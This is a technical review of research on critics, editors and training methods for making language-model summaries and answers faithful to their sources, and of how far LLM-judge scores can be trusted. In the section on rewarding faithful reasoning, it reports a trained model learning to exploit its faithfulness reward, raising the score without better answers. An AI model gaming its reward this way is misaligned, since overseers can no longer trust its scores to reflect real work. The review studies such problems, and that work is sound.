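The general critics helped in most cases, but usually less than a critic aimed at factual errors. With GPT-4 as the editor, SelFee's and Shepherd's feedback both led to larger Likert gains on UltraChat than DCR's did, so the paper's claim that DCR's feedback gave the largest gains on every measure isn't quite right. SelFee's feedback barely raised the AlignScore there, so it's unclear whether the summaries became more faithful.

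As a critic, Llama 3 8B with no extra training did at least as well as all three general critics when it was also the editor. Telling a critic exactly what kind of error to look for seems to matter more than training it to give general feedback. The editor also mattered, since feedback from Shepherd or UltraCM lowered both scores on interviews when the weaker Llama 2 7B did the editing.

Wadhwa and colleagues noticed that the general critics tended to write about missing details even when prompted to check factual consistency. This could help with long-form answers, where missing information is often the main fault, provided the editor took the additions from the passages. Moving a critic of factual errors from summaries to answers is probably a smaller change than the one these critics faced, since it would still have to detect the same kind of fault.

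### The objection that models cannot correct themselves

Jie Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside information. A model that gets a problem wrong may not be able to tell, and revising its answer may then do harm.

The maths results in *Self-Refine* fit this objection. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, and the three models tested gained between 0 and 0.2 points. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gains exceeded 5%. Newer models have some of the same trouble. Most of the 34 models tested in *RefineBench* (2025) had improved little by the fifth turn when nobody told them what to fix, though some, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did improve on legal questions.

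The objection applies only partly to document-based refinement, because the document is outside information. The model doesn't have to remember when the Marrow Bridge will reopen, since it can look in the article. But having the document doesn't guarantee that the model will find the error. GPT-4o had the transcripts when direct refinement lowered the MiniCheck score of the meeting summaries, and the verifier in the cardiology study had the guidelines when it refuted correct claims.

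The reply is weaker for retrieved passages than for summaries, because the passages may not contain a correction. If they don't, the editor can delete the claim about acoustic sensors but can correct it only from memory, which is the problem raised in the objection.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the document more systematically. A language model writes questions about the summary's claims and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the document. If the answers differ too much, the question and the document's answer become feedback for the next revision. For the Marrow Bridge, the question might be when the council expects to reopen it. The summary's answer, "in September", and the document's, "in the autumn", share only one word. Their similarity is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6, so the editor receives "in the autumn" as the correction.

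The system also measures coverage, by writing questions about the document and checking whether the summary answers them. The unanswered questions become feedback too.

| Summaries | Consistency, all summaries | Consistency, low-scoring summaries | Coverage, all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +6.7% | +47.4% | +39.7% |
| CNN news | +6.6% | +35.8% | +16.6% |
| Daily Mail news | +0.1% | +35.3% | +8.9% |
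| arXiv papers | −5.9% | +28.4% | +10.2% |
| PubMed papers | +4.5% | +45.2% | +35.5% |

The large gains for low-scoring summaries probably overstate the effect, for two reasons. If the scores are noisy, some summaries will score low by chance and tend to score higher the next time even without editing. The module that writes the feedback also calculates the final score, so an editor that follows the feedback is likely to get a high score. The results for all summaries avoid the first problem but not the second, and they show little change in consistency.

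Coverage rose on arXiv papers, but consistency fell. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model asked to include more may add material that is in the document but doesn't belong in that context. They recommend correcting inconsistencies before filling gaps, although they address coverage first in their own procedure.

They believe the approach extends to other text that needs verifiable accuracy, but they tested it only on summaries. Some of it might suit question answering better than summarisation. Human evaluators judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. In question answering, the user has already asked the question, so the system only needs to divide it into parts. Finding the correct answers would be harder, since the passages may not contain them.

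### Training the writer instead of editing its text

An editing model has to run on every answer, which takes time and computation. The alternative is to train the model that writes the answers to make fewer unsupported statements.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, collected about 112,000 summaries by four small models and had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words. They then trained the models to imitate the faithful summaries and avoid the marked words in the unfaithful ones. In one version, called unlikelihood training, each marked word adds a penalty proportional to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. Before weighting, the penalty falls from about 2.3 when p is 0.9 to about 0.1 when p is 0.1.

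Another version, gradient ascent, uses log p instead. Log p falls without limit as p approaches 0, so training can always reduce the loss further by making the word less likely. Gradient ascent helped slightly when the marked words had a weight of 0.01, but higher weights could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training remained stable with weights as high as 0.7.

A third method trains a separate copy of the model on unfaithful summaries and subtracts part of what that copy learned. It worked best for Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of chat conversations, raising the faithfulness rating from 4.58 out of 5 with training on faithful summaries alone to 4.76. GPT-4o provided both the ratings and the training labels, but AlignScore also rose, from 0.900 to 0.928. All the training and test texts were summaries.

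Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a model that searches several times before answering a question. After each search, the model writes its reasoning, and a second model judges whether it properly uses what the search returned. Training mainly rewards a correct final answer, with a small extra reward for faithful reasoning. Over seven sets of short-answer questions, the average faithfulness score rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%.

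Training used questions from only two of the seven sets, so results on the other five show how well the improvement carries over. Average faithfulness rose by 0.138 on the two sets used in training and by 0.069 on the other five, though it hardly changed on one of those. Only about half of the improvement carried over to the new questions, even though the task was still to give short answers after a search. Moving from summaries to long answers is a bigger change. The closest evidence on that move comes from a detector, MiniCheck, which became better at checking answers partly by training on one-sentence news summaries.

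The timing of the faithfulness reward also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues applied it from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766, but only 43.3% of the answers were correct, about the same as without the reward. They concluded that the trained model had learned to exploit the reward, and got better answers by introducing it gradually after the first pass through the training data. One model gave both the reward and the final faithfulness scores, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases.

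## How far the scores can be trusted

The recipe raised the long-form answers' MiniCheck score from 76.7 to 82.0 and their Likert rating from 3.5 to 4.1. Both scores come from language models, so they show that the answers became more faithful only if the models apply the same standard, however strict, to the original and edited text. A model that scores edited text more leniently can give it a higher score even if it is no more faithful.

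### Judges related to the pipeline

In the test by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the final edits and an early 2024 version of GPT-4 gave the Likert ratings. If both models misread a passage as implying some claim, GPT-4o leaves the claim in and GPT-4 does not lower its rating for it. MiniCheck provides a second score that is only partly independent, because its developers used GPT-4 to write much of its training data. GPT-4o also extracted and verified the claims for VeriScore in the run without context.

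*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a detector's score can rise when the labels come from the same model. The researchers collected answers to questions with reference passages, and up to six people labelled each sentence. They then scored several detectors against these labels and against labels from a language model. One detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three examples in its prompt, was 93.0% accurate by the model's labels but only 73.8% accurate by the human ones. The labelling model was apparently the same Claude without the examples, since the two have identical reported accuracy. A detector trained from Mistral 7B, an unrelated model, was less accurate by the model's labels (68.5%) than by the human ones (72.7%).

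GPT-4 and GPT-4o are less closely related than two prompts for one model, so the effect on the Likert ratings is probably smaller. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

Using the same model to find errors and score the result, as DCR does with MiniCheck, is even riskier. At its accuracy on interview summaries, MiniCheck flags about 119 sentences for every 100 real errors, 55 of them wrongly. If an editor revised all 119 until MiniCheck accepted them, the score would show 119 corrections, of which at most 64 would be real. The 36 errors MiniCheck missed would be scored as supported both before and after editing.

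DCR uses MiniCheck both to detect faithfulness errors and to score the result. MAMM-Refine detects errors with GPT-4o and Claude and uses MiniCheck only for scoring, so its MiniCheck gains are more convincing than DCR's.

### Wan and colleagues' human checks

Wan and colleagues compared GPT-4's Likert ratings of 25 interview summaries with their own ratings, which they made blind using the same prompt. The Kendall correlation was 0.46. If there are no ties, this means that GPT-4 and the researchers put 73% of the pairs of summaries in the same order. With only 25 summaries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. Wan and colleagues note that 0.46 is close to the 0.43 reported for G-Eval, an established judge of the same kind.

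The recipe had produced all 25 summaries, so the check shows that GPT-4 can, to some extent, tell better refined summaries from worse ones. It did not test whether GPT-4 favours refined summaries over originals, which matters more for measuring a gain.

In their other check, two of the researchers judged whether each of 50 critiques described the same error as the linguist's explanation. Their agreement with each other was 0.80. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.61, so it was a noticeably worse judge than a second person.

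The researchers report no human check of the long-form answers. They argue that the automatic scores correlate well with human judgements of faithfulness, and that workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, are expensive and unreliable. They accept that a gap between the scores and human judgement remains, and report statistical significance instead. But a significance test only indicates whether a difference in scores would probably recur on other answers, not whether the score measures faithfulness. The cost argument is also weaker for checking 100 answers than for checking all four datasets, since the researchers had already judged 75 items themselves.

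A judge that does well on one sample may do worse on the next. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers adjusted a judging prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro using 540 texts that they had labelled. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.555 on those texts but only 0.350 on 108 new ones chosen in the same way. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.71 on both. The first sample alone would not have shown that DeepSeek's agreement would fall on new texts. Moving from interview summaries to long answers is a bigger change than moving between two samples of the same kind.

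### Three judges, one ranking

In their repair study, Mulakkayala and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B both to decide which claims needed repair and to serve as the main judge of the results, so they added judges from two other model families, Llama and Gemma. All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, although the difference between replacement and rewriting was not significant with Llama.

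The estimated benefit of the repairs depended heavily on which model judged the responses. Mulakkayala and colleagues report that the estimates differed by a factor of up to about nine. That matches the figures for deletion, which lowered the share of faulty responses by 39.2 points with Qwen as judge and 4.3 with Gemma. But for rewriting, the reductions were 28.4 and 1.5 points, which differ by a factor of more than eighteen.

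Across the four versions, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.072 to 0.481. Of the original responses that people had marked as clean, Qwen called only 25.6% clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Some of these rejections were probably right, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. Yu and colleagues report that a later annotation of a subset of 408 responses raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. In their own review, nearly four in ten of the responses marked as clean had hidden errors. Even if the same share applied here and Qwen rejected every response with a hidden error, it would have accepted only about 42% of the sound responses.

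Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that explains how a ranking can survive such errors. Let θ be the true share of sound answers, q₁ the share of sound answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of faulty ones that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If θ rises by some amount and the judge's error rates stay the same, p rises by that amount multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. A better-than-chance judge has a positive J, so it ranks the versions correctly, but it understates the difference between them unless it is perfect. The table shows two invented judges. The lenient one has the example error rates from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

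| | Before repair | After repair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly sound | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Lenient judge (accepts 90% of sound answers, 30% of faulty) | 66% | 78% | 12 points |
| Strict judge (accepts 20% of sound answers, 2% of faulty) | 12.8% | 16.4% | 3.6 points |

Both judges' scores correctly show that repair helped, but their percentages are wrong both before and after it. With enough human labels to estimate q₁ and q₀, someone could solve the formula for θ to recover the true shares.

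All this depends on the error rates staying the same for every version. Suppose repair leaves the share of sound answers at 60%, but the lenient judge now accepts 50% of the faulty ones because a related model has rewritten them. The share of all answers it accepts still rises from 66% to 74%.

The error rates did not stay the same in the repair study. If Qwen had wrongly rejected 74.4% of sound responses in every version, it would have rejected at least that share even after a perfect repair. After deletion it rejected only 54.4%. Llama and Gemma also rejected a smaller share after deletion than their false-rejection rates would imply. One likely reason is that many of the apparent false alarms were real errors that people had missed. Another is that deletion shortens a text, which leaves less for a judge to reject by mistake.

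Response length could have a large effect on the scores. Suppose every response is flawless, but a judge wrongly rejects 15% of sound claims at random. The judge would fail 75% of responses of the original length, but 58% after deletion, 63% after replacement and 67% after rewriting, because these versions contain different numbers of claims. Qwen actually failed 54%, 62% and 65% of the repaired versions, respectively. Length doesn't explain why Qwen rejected as many as 94% of the originals, so the repairs probably did remove errors. But length alone could produce the ranking of the three repairs, and all three judges would share that bias.

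### When the ranking is wrong

Fiedler found a real case in which different error rates reversed a ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both results with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points. Each system under comparison may therefore need its own sample of human labels.

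The judge can also rank two systems wrongly when they are nearly tied. On maths questions, the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the judge's scores put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points, a statistically significant gap. These were exam questions rather than tests of faithfulness, but the same problem could affect the recipe's 1.9-point lead over the plain pipeline. A judge that treated the two systems' edits slightly differently could produce a lead of that size.

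Comparisons between summaries and answers have the same problem. *LEMON* (2026) reports that when Qwen 2.5 32B labelled responses on RAGTruth's tasks, its errors were mostly false alarms, concentrated in answers and descriptions of data. In the repair study, where Qwen was the judge, rewriting seemed to help summaries more than answers. Part of that difference may come from Qwen's errors.

Newer judges still disagree about whole answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers for faithfulness. When the scores were reduced to pass or fail, the two models agreed on 78.2% of the answers, but chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement, so kappa was only 0.353. The paper therefore reports differences and rankings rather than absolute levels of faithfulness.

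Judging single claims seems to work better. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two human annotators on claims from AI search answers. Each model agreed with each annotator on 80.4% to 95.0% of the claims. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both labelled.

Long passages make the task harder. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell from 0.71 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on passages over 5,000. The recipe's test used WebGPT answers, which are based on short quotes and were probably easier to score than answers based on full web pages would be.

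### Errors in the human labels

Comparing a judge with human annotators is useful only if the annotators are right. Chen and colleagues found that after two rounds of training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, and pairs that agreed were correct 89%. Annotators also overlook errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) raised its count of annotated errors from 1,627 to 2,131 after researchers reviewed suggestions from a language model.

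In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied how people label a whole summary. One unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful by the usual definition, but the researchers suspected that annotators accept a summary if most of its sentences are supported.

To test this, they had five open models label each sentence 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). They compared the human label for the whole summary with the average sentence label and with the lowest, which follows the strict rule because it is 1 only if every sentence is faithful. If the models made no mistakes, a strict annotator's labels would correlate perfectly with the lowest label and less well with the average (0.89 for three sentences that each have an 80% chance of being faithful). If human labels correlate with the average at least as strongly as with the lowest label, the annotators are probably not applying the strict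 rule. This conclusion holds only if the models' error rates are low enough, because wrongly labelling one faithful sentence 0 changes the lowest label much more than the average.

The average matched the labels better with all five models on two benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two. Several problems weaken this evidence. On HaluEval, one of the first two benchmarks, the labels record which summaries ChatGPT wrote to be wrong, rather than an annotator's judgment. The other, AggreFact-Other, is mostly text from answers, so it is closer to long-form question answering. But 54% of the hand-checked sentences were too unclear or fragmentary to judge, which left only 28 for estimating the models' error rates. The estimates are within the limit the proof requires, but for three of the five models the margin of error extends beyond it.

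The manual review of TofuEval, the benchmark on which Wan and colleagues tuned the recipe, is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues split each summary sentence into about five smaller claims on average. In 13.9% of the sentences that linguists had accepted, all five models rejected at least one claim. Zhang and colleagues checked ten of these sentences against the transcripts and confirmed an error in four. One stated that a city would provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, but the transcript reported only a recommendation to approve the terms.

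If four in ten of all the flagged sentences contain an error, about 5.6% of the accepted sentences do. Only ten were checked, so the true figure could be from about 2% to 10%, and that range doesn't count errors that some of the models missed. At 5.6%, and if errors are independent, a three-sentence summary in which linguists accepted every sentence would have a 16% chance of containing an error they missed. If the same rate applied to question answering, the chance would be 25% for a five-sentence answer and 44% for a ten-sentence one.

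Whole-answer ratings are a poor standard for long answers. The MiniCheck score is an average, so four well-supported sentences can outweigh a fifth that gives the wrong answer. If annotators also average, their ratings will agree with the score even when both give too little weight to the same serious error. A better check would have annotators label each claim in the 100 answers separately, before and after editing, without knowing which version they are reading.
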